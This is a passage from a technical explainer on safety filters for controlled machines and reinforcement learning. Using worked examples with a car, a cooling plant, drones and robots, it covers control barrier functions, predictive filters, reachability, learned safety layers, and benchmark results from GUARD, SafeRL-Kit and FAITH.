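A half-space is closed and convex, so the projection theorem applies whenever the permitted set contains at least one action. Limits on motor torque or braking usually add more linear inequalities, which keep the set convex. With one barrier function and no such limits, the half-space formula gives the projection without a solver. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. If the action entered the dynamics non-linearly, the permitted set could have any shape, and the theorem might not apply.

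The cap u1 + u2 ≤ 1 can arise from a limit on the state. Suppose the two buildings draw chilled water from a tank that contains s units, refills at a rate of 0.8 and must not run dry. Then ds/dt = 0.8 − u1 − u2, and with h = s and α = 1 the barrier condition becomes u1 + u2 ≤ 0.8 + s. When the tank contains 0.2 units, the total flow must not exceed 1, so projection changes the proposal (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3), as before. As the tank empties, the cap falls towards 0.8, where the buildings can draw water no faster than the tank refills.

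### The car and the wall

The distance d falls at rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate of the acceleration a. Therefore

dh/dt = −v − va/5

At d = 15 and v = 10, the spare distance is h = 15 − 10 = 5, and dh/dt = −10 − 2a. With α = 1, the barrier condition is −10 − 2a ≥ −5, or a ≤ −2.5. If the policy proposes an acceleration of +1, the filter replaces it with −2.5.

Other values of α give different limits in the same state:

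| α | Highest permitted acceleration | Executed action when the policy proposes +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.75 | −3.75 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |

A small α makes the filter intervene early, far from the wall. A large α delays intervention but then requires harder braking, which leaves less margin for error if the brakes are weak or sampling is slow.

Suppose the policy keeps proposing +1 and α is 1. After one second, the car is about 6.5 metres from the wall and has slowed to 6.8 metres per second. After two seconds, it is about 1.6 metres away and moving at 3 metres per second. After three, it is a quarter of a metre away and moving at about a quarter of a metre per second. The braking peaks at about 3.9, within the limit of 5. In theory, the car keeps getting closer but never touches the wall.

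For a moving car, the general form of the limit is

a ≤ −5 + 5αh/v

At h = 0, the constraint is a ≤ −5 for any α. The brakes can reach −5 but no lower, so −5 is the only safe command. When h is positive, the limit is higher than −5, so the brakes can still meet it. There is therefore a safe command to project onto whenever h ≥ 0, which makes h a valid barrier function for this car.

When h is negative, as it is at 8 metres, the limit is below −5 and the set of permitted commands is empty. In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues describe a practical advantage of the barrier condition, which is that it drives a system back into the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. This requires an action that increases h. The car has no such action while it is moving forward, because full braking only keeps h constant.

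The barrier condition also rejects some safe actions, so the half-space is smaller than the full safe action set. At 15 metres, the car could accelerate at +1 for a tenth of a second and still be able to stop, but with α = 1 the filter makes it brake at 2.5. The designer accepts this restriction in exchange for a smoother response and an easy calculation.

### Cruise control

Ames and colleagues tested their method in simulation on adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a chosen speed but slows down behind slower traffic. The car had a mass of 1,650 kilograms and a target speed of 22 metres per second. It started at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car doing 10. The safety rule came from the driving advice to keep a distance of "half the speedometer", which they wrote as

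h = D − 1.8v

where D is the distance to the car in front in metres. Behind a car doing 10 metres per second, the following car must therefore stay at least 18 metres back once it has matched that speed.

The quadratic program has the barrier condition as a hard constraint and the target speed as a soft one, which it can violate for a penalty, so it still has a solution when the two conflict. In the simulation, the car reached its target speed when the road allowed it, matched the speed of the car in front when it had to, and kept the required distance throughout.

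However, the first version put no limit on the wheel force, and the car accelerated and braked harder than typical comfort limits allow. For example, suppose the car reaches the minimum distance while doing 22 metres per second behind a car that holds a steady 10. The gap closes at 12 metres per second, so 1.8v must fall just as fast to keep h from dropping below zero. That takes a deceleration of about 6.7 metres per second squared, while the comfort limit in the simulation was a quarter of gravitational acceleration, or about 2.5.

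To fix this, Ames and colleagues changed the barrier function h to account for the distance the car could lose if both cars braked as hard as their limits allowed. The car then braked earlier and satisfied both the distance rule and the force limits. They tried two versions of the function, one whose safe set was close to the largest possible and one with a simpler formula that was more cautious. The less cautious version let the car follow the one in front more closely.

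They treated lane keeping similarly. The centre of the car had to stay within 0.9 metres of the centre of the lane, and its sideways acceleration could be at most 0.3 times gravity. Their h is the sideways distance left to the 0.9-metre limit minus the distance needed to stop drifting, so it has the same form as h in the example of the car and the wall. Both limits held in a simulation on a curved road at about 100 kilometres per hour.

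### When the action works only through later derivatives

If a designer uses the stated constraint directly and sets h = d, the barrier condition puts no limit on the action, because dh/dt = −v doesn't contain the acceleration. The acceleration first appears in the second derivative of d, so control engineers say that d has *relative degree* 2. Most limits on position have this problem when the action is a force or a torque.

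One solution is to build a second barrier on top of the first. Define

b = dh/dt + p₁h

where p₁ is a positive constant. If b stays non-negative, then dh/dt ≥ −p₁h, which is the ordinary barrier condition for h. To keep b non-negative, the filter enforces the same kind of condition on b:

db/dt ≥ −p₂b

For the car, b = p₁d − v. With both constants equal to 1, keeping b non-negative means that the speed in metres per second never exceeds the distance in metres. The condition on b is then a ≤ d − 2v. At d = 15 and v = 10, the car needs a ≤ −5, which is just within its braking limit.

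Ames and colleagues call this construction an *exponential control barrier function* in their 2019 overview. It can handle constraints that the action affects only through the third or a later derivative if one more function is added for each extra derivative. The constants must be positive, and every function in the chain must be non-negative at the start. They applied it to a simulated two-legged robot walking on stepping stones. The barriers kept the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it landed on the stone. *High-order control barrier functions* generalise the construction by replacing the constants with increasing functions. The *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) treats them as one of three main types, alongside regular and adaptive ones.

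The construction does not account for braking limits. At 12 metres and 10 metres per second, the same constants require a ≤ −8, although full braking at 5 would stop the car with 2 metres to spare. Raising both constants to 1.5 relaxes the current limit to −3. But if the policy braked only as hard as the filter required, the required deceleration would reach about 5.7 half a second later, more than the brakes can provide. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues notes that its method for higher relative degree may fail when the action has limits, and describes the design of barrier functions for this case as an open question.

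### Finding a valid barrier function

The main difficulty is therefore finding h. Any smooth function can describe a region of states, but it is a valid barrier function only if, at every point of that region, some available action satisfies the condition. For the car, the stopping-distance formula gives a valid h. A walking robot or a quadrotor near several obstacles has no such simple formula.

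Ames and colleagues (2019) describe how to construct h from an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving. For each state, h is the lowest value the stated quantity would reach if the machine began the manoeuvre now. For the car, that quantity is the distance to the wall, and full braking reduces it to d − v²/10, the h used above. Under mild conditions, this h is a valid barrier function, because the manoeuvre itself is always a permitted action.

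How good h is depends on the manoeuvre. If the designer chose braking at 3 metres per second squared, h for the car at 15 metres and 10 metres per second would be 15 − 100/6, or about −1.7. The filter would treat the state as unsafe even though the car could easily stop by braking fully. For most machines, h also has no formula, so the computer has to simulate the manoeuvre from the present state and estimate how h changes with each state variable. Ames and colleagues note that this becomes computationally challenging as the number of state variables grows.

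Another method searches for a polynomial h whose required inequalities can be written as sums of squares. A sum of squares is never negative, so finding such an h also proves that it is valid. The dynamics must be polynomial too. Because some unknowns in the inequalities multiply each other, the algorithm has to fix some of them, solve for the rest and repeat. The set it finds may be smaller than necessary. Researchers have used this approach to compute barrier functions for lane keeping and cruise control.

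With several obstacles, even valid barrier functions can conflict. For example, one barrier might require the car to brake at 2.5 or more because of the wall, while another forbids braking harder than 1 because a lorry is close behind. Each constraint allows some action, but no action satisfies both. Chen and colleagues combine the barrier functions h₁, …, h_M for M obstacles into one smooth function:

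−(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M))

The smooth minimum of M barrier functions, with sharpness parameter β, is never larger than the smallest of them and at most (log M)/β below it. With two obstacles and β = 5, the difference is at most 0.14. This excludes a thin strip of safe states, but the filter then has only one constraint and needs no solver. However, using this formula doesn't guarantee that some available action will satisfy the combined constraint.

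Recent theory often assumes this part of the problem is solved. Chen and colleagues assume that h is given and place no limits on the size of the action, as do Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. Their results describe how the machine behaves once a valid filter is in place. Predictive and reachability-based filters obtain the safe set in other ways.

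### Safe but stuck

A machine with a valid filter may still never reach its goal. For example, suppose a point robot moves in a plane and each action sets its velocity. Its goal is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred 3 units above the goal. When the robot is at (x1, x2), the policy proposes the velocity (−6x1, −x2), which corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones. Without the obstacle, the robot would reach the goal from anywhere.

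When the robot is at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), the policy proposes (0, −4.5), which points straight into the obstacle. The safe actions here are those with no downward component, so the nearest one is (0, 0) and the robot stops. Because the state no longer changes, the policy keeps proposing the same action and the robot stays at this point, which is called an *undesired equilibrium*.

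This equilibrium is also stable. If something pushes the robot a small distance ε to one side along the surface, the policy's sideways correction pulls it back at a speed of 6ε, while the downward part of the proposal, acting along the sloping surface, moves it away at 3ε. The robot therefore returns to the top. If the policy corrected both directions equally, the pull back would be only ε. The equilibrium would still exist but would be unstable, so the robot would slide off, go around the obstacle and reach the goal.

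The obstacle and the weights come from Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. They studied a controller that puts the goal and the barrier into one quadratic program, as in the cruise control example. Their simulated robot also got stuck at the top of the obstacle, even when it started well away, at (4, 4). The problem therefore doesn't require complicated dynamics or an oddly shaped obstacle.

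Mestres and colleagues give an exact test for where a filter that modifies an existing controller will leave the machine stuck. It gets stuck at points on the boundary (h = 0) where the correction exactly cancels the motion the controller would have produced. The location of these points doesn't depend on α or on which valid h the designer uses to describe the same safe set, so adjusting α cannot remove them.

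For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues also count the equilibria. If the unsafe region is bounded, there are 2l − 1, of which l are *saddle points*, which attract the system from some directions and repel it in others. The robot's obstacle has three equilibria (l = 2), a stable point at the top and two saddle points on its sides at a height of 3.6. A robot that touches the obstacle above that height moves to the top and stays there, while one that touches it lower down gets past it.

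The same paper shows that a filter can also make the system circle forever in a *limit cycle*, or move away without bound, even though the original controller would have reached its goal from every starting point. Stable undesired equilibria can appear even when the safe set is convex. In one example with a non-convex obstacle, they appear whichever stabilising controller the designer picks. Suitable filter parameters can keep trajectories bounded under mild assumptions. In systems with two state variables, they can also rule out limit cycles, so the system always ends up at the goal or at one of the undesired equilibria.

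Reis and colleagues proposed changing the controller as well as the filter. They let the program rotate the function that measures progress towards the goal, so that the direction of progress doesn't point straight into the obstacle when the robot nears it. They prove that no equilibria remain on the boundary if h is convex and the actions can move the state in every direction. In their simulations, every trajectory that had previously got stuck reached the goal.

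Chen and colleagues instead tune α, the controller's gains, and the weights that define the filter's distance together. Their algorithm simulates the filtered system from 512 starting points at a time and adjusts the parameters so that the trajectories end closer to the goal. It also keeps the unfiltered controller stable throughout training.

The experiments tested this tuning on a point robot in three settings. Inside a disc-shaped room, the initial controller had two undesired equilibria, one of them stable, and none were observed after training. With a single round obstacle, training removed the stable equilibrium but apparently left an unstable one, which is the best possible result for a linear controller with this type of filter. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were three stable equilibria and one unstable one before training. Afterwards only unstable ones remained,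 and the robot reached the goal from every sampled starting point. The robot in all three tests could move at any speed in any direction, so the results don't show how well the tuning works for a machine with momentum and limited brakes.

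## How is the safe set found when no barrier function is at hand?

Most machines have no formula like the one for the car's stopping distance. Engineers can instead have a computer search for a safe plan at every step, calculate all the safe states before the machine runs, or learn the constraint from recorded data.

### Planning a way out at every step

The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger needs a model that predicts the next state, the limits on states and actions, and a *terminal set* of states where the designers already know how to keep the machine safe. The terminal set can be small, such as the set of states near a stable resting position. For the car, it can contain every state where the car is stopped in front of the wall, since a command of 0 keeps it there.

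For a proposed action u, the filter computes a whole plan of N actions, a₀ to a_{N−1}, by solving this problem:

minimise ‖u − a₀‖ over a₀, …, a_{N−1}, subject to

- x₀ is the present state, and xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, aᵢ) for every step of the plan
- every xᵢ and aᵢ stays within its limits
- x_N is in the terminal set

The objective measures only the distance between the plan's first action and the proposed action. The later actions are included to ensure that a safe continuation exists. If some valid plan starts with the proposed action, the minimum distance is zero and the machine executes the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it executes the first action of the valid plan that starts closest to the proposal. The filter therefore projects onto the set of actions that can begin a valid plan, without requiring an explicit description of that set.

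The machine executes only a₀, and the filter then solves the problem again from the new state. This works only if a valid plan exists there too. If the model is exact, a₀ takes the machine to the predicted state x₁. The remaining actions, a₁ to a_{N−1}, lead from there to the terminal set within all limits. Adding one action that keeps the machine in the terminal set gives a full plan of N actions. The new problem therefore has a solution whatever the policy proposes, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

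Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the machine may leave again, provided that a known controller keeps it within its limits from then on. Then the extra action may not exist, so there may be no new full-length plan. In that case, their algorithm solves the problem with a horizon one step shorter, then two steps shorter, and so on. The rest of the old plan always solves these shorter problems. If the horizon reaches zero, the machine is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

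When the model comes from data, its predictions become less certain further along the plan. The full version of the filter therefore surrounds the planned path with a widening tube that contains the real path with a chosen probability. It tightens the limits on the planned path so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. In a simulated example, a pendulum had to swing up to the top without overshooting, given only a little data from around the bottom.

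### The car again, with half-second steps

Suppose the car is 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and its computer holds each command for half a second. An acceleration of a takes the car 5 + a/8 metres closer and changes its speed to 10 + a/2. Full braking from that speed needs (10 + a/2)²/10 metres, so a valid plan exists only if

10 − a/8 ≥ (10 + a/2)²/10

At a = 0, both sides equal 10. Any positive a lowers the left side and raises the right, so the largest acceptable acceleration is 0. If the policy proposes +1, the car executes 0 and keeps its speed. Half a second later, it is 10 metres from the wall, and the only valid plan is to brake fully for four steps, which stops it exactly at the wall.

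The solver searches over plans of five actions and finds 0, −5, −5, −5, −5, which gives the same limit without using the stopping-distance formula.

In the same state, the barrier filter with α = 1 made the car brake at 2.5, and the braking later peaked at about 3.9. At 10 metres per second, the barrier filter starts to change a proposal of +1 at 22 metres from the wall, while the predictive filter doesn't change it until about 16 metres. The policy's proposals go unchanged for longer, but the car must then brake at full force for two seconds. The objective doesn't prevent such hard braking because it compares only the present action with the present proposal. A designer who wants gentler braking can restrict plans to part of the braking force, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

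The length of the plan also matters. With four steps instead of five, the car at 15 metres would have to stop within two seconds, so the filter would force full braking at once, although the car has 5 metres to spare. With three steps, no valid plan exists. A larger terminal set reduces the number of steps needed. A designer who already knew the whole control invariant set would need only one step, and so would have little need to plan.

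This method requires solving an optimisation problem at every time step. For the car, the model and limits are linear, so the problem is a small quadratic program with five unknowns. A six-joint arm that plans 50 steps ahead has 300 unknowns and non-linear equations of motion, so the solver may run out of time or return a plan whose first action is further from the proposal than necessary. Storing the last plan helps, because the machine can execute the next action from that plan while the solver tries again.

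Small differences between the model and the machine can also leave the filter without a valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second optimisation problem for this case. This problem lets the plan violate constraints with a penalty, so it always has a solution. They proved that solving it leads the machine back towards states where the original filter works, and demonstrated this in numerical examples.

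### Computing every safe state in advance

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* does the search before the machine runs, for all states at once. It needs a model, the limits on the action, and a function ℓ of the state that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car, ℓ can simply be the distance d to the wall. The method computes a *value function*:

V(x) = the largest value, over all ways of acting from x, of the smallest ℓ along the way

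V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have, starting from state x, if it acts as well as possible. If V(x) is negative, the machine will enter the failure set whatever it does; otherwise, some way of acting keeps it out forever. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest control invariant set that avoids the failure set.

The barrier functions built from an emergency manoeuvre worked similarly, but they used a single manoeuvre chosen by the designer. V uses the best of all possible manoeuvres, so it leaves out no safe state. For the car approaching the wall, the best manoeuvre is full braking, so V = d − v²/10, the same function as before.

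To compute V when there is no formula, the computer uses the fact that

V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))}

In words, the smallest future margin is the lower of the margin now and the smallest margin from the next state onwards. The computer starts with V = ℓ everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, covering one more future step each time, until the values stop changing.

When the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, its value starts at 8, the current distance. With half-second steps again, the next three rounds lower the value to about 3.6, 0.5 and −1.4, and the fourth lowers it to −2, where it stays. The value doesn't turn negative until the third round, which looks a second and a half ahead. The final −2 means that even under full braking the car would need 2 more metres to stop before the wall.

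In continuous time, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. If wind or another driver can also affect the machine, the calculation uses their worst possible effect, which makes the safe set smaller.

Once the value function has been computed, filtering is quick. An action is safe if it leads to a state with V ≥ 0, and the filter projects onto the set of safe actions. At 15 metres, this allows the car accelerations up to 0, as the predictive filter did. The two methods agree because both determine whether the car can stay safe after an action, but the predictive filter does so only for the current state, at run time.

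The usual methods store V at the points of a grid, so the memory they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 2,500 values. Six variables need about 16 billion values, or about 62 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and seven need about 3 terabytes. Grid methods therefore become impractical at about six variables. A drone has 12, with three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

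A neural network can replace the grid. Instead of storing a value for every grid point, engineers train the network to satisfy the rule above at sampled states. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one from recorded experience, without a model of the machine, and explain why the result is only an estimate. The network's approximation may simply be wrong in some states. The training also uses a discount factor γ below 1, which mixes the present margin into the value:

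V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))}

This can make a state look safe when a crash is unavoidable. With 9 metres left and a speed of 10 metres per second, the car will overshoot by a metre even under full braking, so the true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about +0.75, because the current 9 metres outweigh the crash two seconds later. With γ = 0.99, it is about −0.8, which has the correct sign, but states closer to the boundary can still get the wrong one. Even a perfectly trained network would reproduce these errors, which is one reason to add a safety margin.

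### Learning the constraint from logged data

Dalal and colleagues wanted a filter for plants whose operators have logs of past operation but no accurate model. Their safety layer learns only how the next action affects each quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature. If c is the present value of such a quantity, the model for its next value is

next c ≈ c + g(x)·a

Here g(x) is a vector that a small neural network computes from the state. It estimates how much each component of the action raises c. The network can depend on the state in complicated ways, but the prediction is linear in the action, so the limit c ≤ C becomes a half-space. The projection of a proposal u onto it is

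u − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·u − C)/‖g‖²)

This is the half-space formula again, and it takes three lines of code.

With several limits, the layer computes λ for each one and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This gives the nearest safe action if at most one limit is active at a time, but otherwise the corrected action can break a limit. In the small cooling plant, let the total flow be capped at 1 and the second building's valve be limited to 0.2. The proposal (0.9, 0.5) then gives λ = 0.2 for the cap and 0.3 for the valve. The layer applies only the valve correction and returns (0.9, 0.2), which exceeds the cap by 0.1. The nearest safe action is (0.8, 0.2).

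Dalal and colleagues argue that assuming at most one active limit at a time is reasonable for an object that avoids obstacles, since only one obstacle is closest at a time. For limits that are often active together, they suggest learning a single combined quantity, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls. A full solver would also handle several active limits, but it would need more computation.

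Their four simulated tasks were of this kind. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target inside an interval or a cube, with the policy setting its velocity. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target between two walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena, with the policy setting its thrust. To train g, they first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. A network with 10 hidden neurons was enough.

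With the safety layer, the evaluation episodes contained no violations in any of the four tasks, across ten training runs each. For comparison, the researchers penalized approaching the walls, testing six widths for the penalty zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned a useful policy. Without it, the spaceship kept hitting the walls, which ended the episode before it could find the reward.

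The count of zero excludes the random episodes that produced the training data, which ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. A real plant would need another way to prevent harm during data collection. Dalal and colleagues point to the conservative backup controllers that take over in many plants when a limit is near.

A more accurate model did not always make a better safety layer. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse. They concluded that how widely the data covered the possible actions mattered more than the average prediction error.

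The layer checks only one step ahead, so it relies on a margin to account for momentum. In the experiments, it started correcting the ball 0.1 units from the edge of its unit-sized region, and the spaceship 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. This works if speeds stay low enough for the margin. For the car, a margin of 10 metres would be enough at 10 metres per second, but at 20 metres per second the car would need 40 metres. A 40-metre margin would cover both speeds but also keep even a very slow car 40 metres from the wall.

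### What later benchmarks measured

In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later tested the safety layer on two harder tasks, both in simulated driving. In the first, a car earned reward for driving along a road but had to stay below 1.5 metres per second. Without constraints, it broke the limit at almost every step. With the safety layer, the violation rate was 33% according to the results table, but around 10% according to the text. The best method tested, which added a fixed penalty for predicted violations to the training objective, had a rate of 2%.

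In the second task, the car drove through dense traffic. It succeeded in 73% of episodes with either method, but it averaged about 13 violations per episode with the safety layer and about 4 with the penalty method. Zhang and colleagues attributed the safety layer's extra violations to its linear approximation and to its considering only the next step.

SafeRL-Kit's version of the layer differed from the original in ways that probably hurt its performance. The original predicted a continuous quantity, such as the distance to a wall, which gives warning before a violation. In SafeRL-Kit, the cost was 0 for a safe step and 1 for an unsafe one, so it gave no warning. SafeRL-Kit also trained the model alongside the policy instead of beforehand, and left the corrections off for the first part of training. The results show how well the layer worked in that setting, but they don't contradict the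 zero violations reported in 2018.

The GUARD benchmark of Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on a wider range of robots. They added it to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm without constraints, and compared the two. The following results are from a task in which each robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding eight hazardous areas. They are averages over two training runs:

| Robot | Cost per episode, TRPO alone | Cost per episode, with safety layer | Return, TRPO alone | Return, with safety layer |
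|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.68 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 23.86 | 0.48 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Two-legged walker | 9.81 | 12.74 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 7.97 | 45.98 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

The layer cut the drone's cost by almost 90% and the arm's by 98%, though both earned much less reward. It raised the ant's cost almost sixfold. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the ant's highly non-linear dynamics, which the linear model can't capture. If g points in the wrong direction, the correction can push the robot towards the hazard.

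These mixed results may explain why the GUARD paper says in one passage that action-correcting methods reduce cost better and in another ranks them last for safety. An average over all robots would hide the difference between the arm and the ant. Two training runs are very few for comparing learning algorithms, but the ant's result is unlikely to be due to chance, since its cost also rose about fivefold in a separate ball-pushing task.

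### Training a network to do the projection

With a linear model, the safe actions form a half-space, which makes projection easy, but the model can be badly wrong. A neural value function can represent more complicated dynamics, but the safe actions no longer form a half-space, so finding the nearest safe action requires a search at every step. FAITH avoids this search by training another network to approximate the projection.

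This network takes the state x and the proposed action u, and outputs a correction. The robot executes the corrected action a, clipped to its permitted range. Training minimises

‖a − u‖² + λ max(0, Q(x, a) + δ)

Q(x, a) is a learned estimate of the *peak harm*, the worst value the harm measure will reach if the robot executes a and then acts as safely as it can. A positive value means a violation is coming, so the sign is the opposite of V's. The margin δ allows for errors. The first term keeps the executed action close to the proposal, and the second penalises actions with predicted harm. The second term's weight λ grows during training until that term dominates.

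The formula still gives an answer when no action is safe, a case in which ordinary projection is undefined. In *FAITH*, Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser's predicted harm is then at most D²/λ above the lowest possible, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. For the car, D is 10, so with λ = 1,000 the predicted overshoot would be within 0.1 metres of the minimum. The trained network only approximates this minimiser, and the predicted harm may differ from the real harm.

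The first test of FAITH used a point moving along a line, with limits at −1 and 1 and a maximum acceleration of 1. This is essentially the car with a wall at each end. The reward was highest beyond the walls, at −2 and 2, so it drew the policy toward the limits. From starting states where safety was possible, FAITH had no violations, and its return of −220.6 was close to the best possible controller's −219.4. From the 350 starting states where a violation was unavoidable, its average overshoot was 0.15, the same as the best possible controller's.

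The result depended heavily on the weight λ. When its maximum was halved, the point still stayed within its limits in 99.99% of runs. When the maximum was cut to a quarter of its usual value, the point stayed within them in only 0.01% of runs, presumably because the penalty no longer outweighed the pull towards the policy's proposal.

The harder test was a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with 29 joints. It had to walk at a commanded velocity without any part of its body entering protected regions, which stood for people nearby. Over 4,096 runs:

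- Without a filter, the robot stayed out of the regions in 80.37% of runs.
- With FAITH, it did so in 99.95%, which means about two failures, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.
- Two barrier filters based on a simplified model of the robot also reached 99.95%, but their returns were 8% and 11% lower than FAITH's.

Much simpler filters were just as safe in this task, so FAITH's advantage was in performance. These filters adjusted only the robot's walking velocity and modeled the robot as a body that follows velocity commands instantly.

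In a second task, the robot received a push at the start of each run. FAITH kept it out of the protected regions in 85.45% of runs, compared with 84.52% for the best barrier filter and 21.53% without a filter. The gap between the two filters is small and could be due to chance. FAITH differed mainly in its response to a strong push, when the robot fell away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance. These falls lowered the average return to about two thirds of the unfiltered level. The experiment did not count falling as unsafe because the constraint was meant to protect people.

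A driving experiment also compared the network with a search that sampled 1,025 actions and chose the closest one that the learned value function rated as safe. The search was 18 times slower and less safe, with 96.88% of runs free of violations compared with 100% for the network, possibly because it favours actions that only just pass the test, where errors in the value function matter most.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that FAITH has no formal guarantee of safety. Their protected regions were areas of the floor, extended upwards without limit, and they didn't measure the force of impacts or the risk of injury. They also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person. The robot kept its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, but they reported no failure rates for the real robot.

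### Replacing a non-convex set with a convex one

The true safe action set is often not convex, in which case engineers usually project onto a convex subset of it. This restores the guarantees that each proposed action has a single nearest point and that small changes in the proposal cause only small changes in the executed action. It also lets the solver reliably finish in time. Every action in the subset is safe, but the machine can no longer use the safe actions outside it.

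Suppose a drone can fly at up to 0.8 metres per second and holds each velocity for one second. A pillar with a radius of 0.5 metres stands with its centre 1 metre ahead, so the drone hits it if the velocity is less than 0.5 from (1, 0). The safe set is not convex, because the velocities (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.5) take the drone safely to either side of the pillar, but their midpoint (0.6, 0) leads straight into it.

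A simple convex subset contains only velocities with a forward component of at most 0.5, so the drone never gets past the front of the pillar. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024) proposes learning flat boundaries of this kind for machines whose equations are unknown. For the proposal (0.7, 0.3), the nearest point in the subset is (0.5, 0.3), a correction of 0.2, while the nearest point in the full safe set is about (0.65, 0.35), a correction of less than 0.08. The filter also changes (0.6, 0.5), which was already safe, to (0.5, 0.5). As a result, the drone flies more slowly than it needs to and may avoid gaps it could have flown through.

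The designer can keep the executed action closer to the proposal by choosing a different half-space for each proposal. If the half-space's boundary touches the forbidden disc at the point nearest to (0.7, 0.3), the projection gives the nearest safe velocity. But the half-space then changes with the proposal, so the executed action can again jump from one side of the obstacle to the other, as in the earlier steering example.

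Another option is to divide the safe set into convex pieces, project the action onto each piece and take the closest result. This finds the nearest safe action but has the same jumps, and the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of obstacles. Ten obstacles with two ways around each can produce 1,024 pieces.

A convex subset can also be empty when the full set is not. Suppose a filter keeps only the steering values that pass an obstacle on the right. If a second obstacle blocks the right, the filter has nothing to project onto, even though the left is clear. To prevent this, the designer can require every subset to contain a known safe action, such as the next action in the predictive filter's stored plan.

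## Is the nearest safe action also the best one?

The nearest safe action is not, in general, the best one. Projection returns the safe action that differs least from the policy's proposal, but even a small change to an action can greatly reduce performance.

Take the small cooling plant again, with its cap of u1 + u2 ≤ 1. Suppose the first building ideally needs a flow of 2 and the second a flow of 1, and the second is a laboratory, where a shortfall matters nine times as much. The cost of an action is then

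(u1 − 2)² + 9(u2 − 1)²

Without the cap, the best action is (2, 1), which has a cost of 0. With the cap, projection again returns (1, 0), which leaves the laboratory with no cooling and has a cost of 1 + 9 = 10.

The best safe action also uses the whole cap, since using any spare flow would lower the cost. Substituting u1 = 1 − u2 turns the cost into (1 + u2)² + 9(u2 − 1)², which is lowest at u2 = 0.8. The best safe action is therefore (0.2, 0.8), which has a cost of 3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6. There, a little extra flow would lower the cost at the same rate in either building, so moving flow between them would not reduce it. At (1, 0), extra flow would lower the cost nine times as fast in the laboratory as in the other building.

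The nearest safe action can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. If the laboratory's weight is w instead of 9, the nearest safe action has a cost of 1 + w, while the best safe action has a cost of 4w/(1 + w), which is always below 4. With w = 99, the costs are 100 and 3.96.

### When the two coincide

The nearest action is best if the penalty for a shortfall is the same in both buildings. The total penalty is then the squared Euclidean distance from (2, 1), which projection minimises.

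More generally, if the cost and the safe set are both convex, a safe point is the best one when the cost falls fastest in a direction that lies in the normal cone at that point. At (1, 0), the normal cone points along (1, 1), but the cost falls fastest along (1, 9), so the point fails this test.

At a corner of the safe set, the normal cone is wide, so the nearest safe action is more often also the best one. Suppose the two steering angles are each limited to between −1 and 1, and the cost is (v1 − 3)² + 9(v2 − 2)². Clipping the unconstrained optimum (3, 2) gives (1, 1), which is also the best safe action. Clipping the unconstrained optimum to a box always gives the best safe action when the cost is a sum of convex terms, one for each component.

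When the action has only one component, as in the car example, the nearest safe action is also the best one if the safe commands form an interval and the cost keeps rising as the command moves away from the proposal in either direction. The problem in the plant example therefore can't arise with the car.

A designer can also change how the projection measures distance. If it weights squared changes to the laboratory's flow nine times as heavily, it returns (0.2, 0.8). This works because the weights match the cost, but in reinforcement learning the cost includes everything that happens later, so nobody knows the right weights in advance.

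### Projecting after learning

Gros and colleagues studied this problem for *Q-learning*. The algorithm estimates Q(x, u), the expected total discounted cost of taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible from then on. The policy picks the action with the lowest estimated cost.

If the machine only executes safe actions, its data can at best make the estimate accurate for those actions. Gros and colleagues assume that the estimate is exact for every safe action. If the action with the lowest estimate is safe, it is optimal and projection leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the projected action may not be optimal, for the same reason that (1, 0) isn't.

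Their remedy is to search for the lowest estimate among the safe actions only:

minimise Q(x, v) over v, subject to v ∈ U(x)

Choosing the safe action with the lowest Q in every state provably gives the best safe policy. A better policy would have to choose, in some state, a safe action with an even lower Q, which is impossible.

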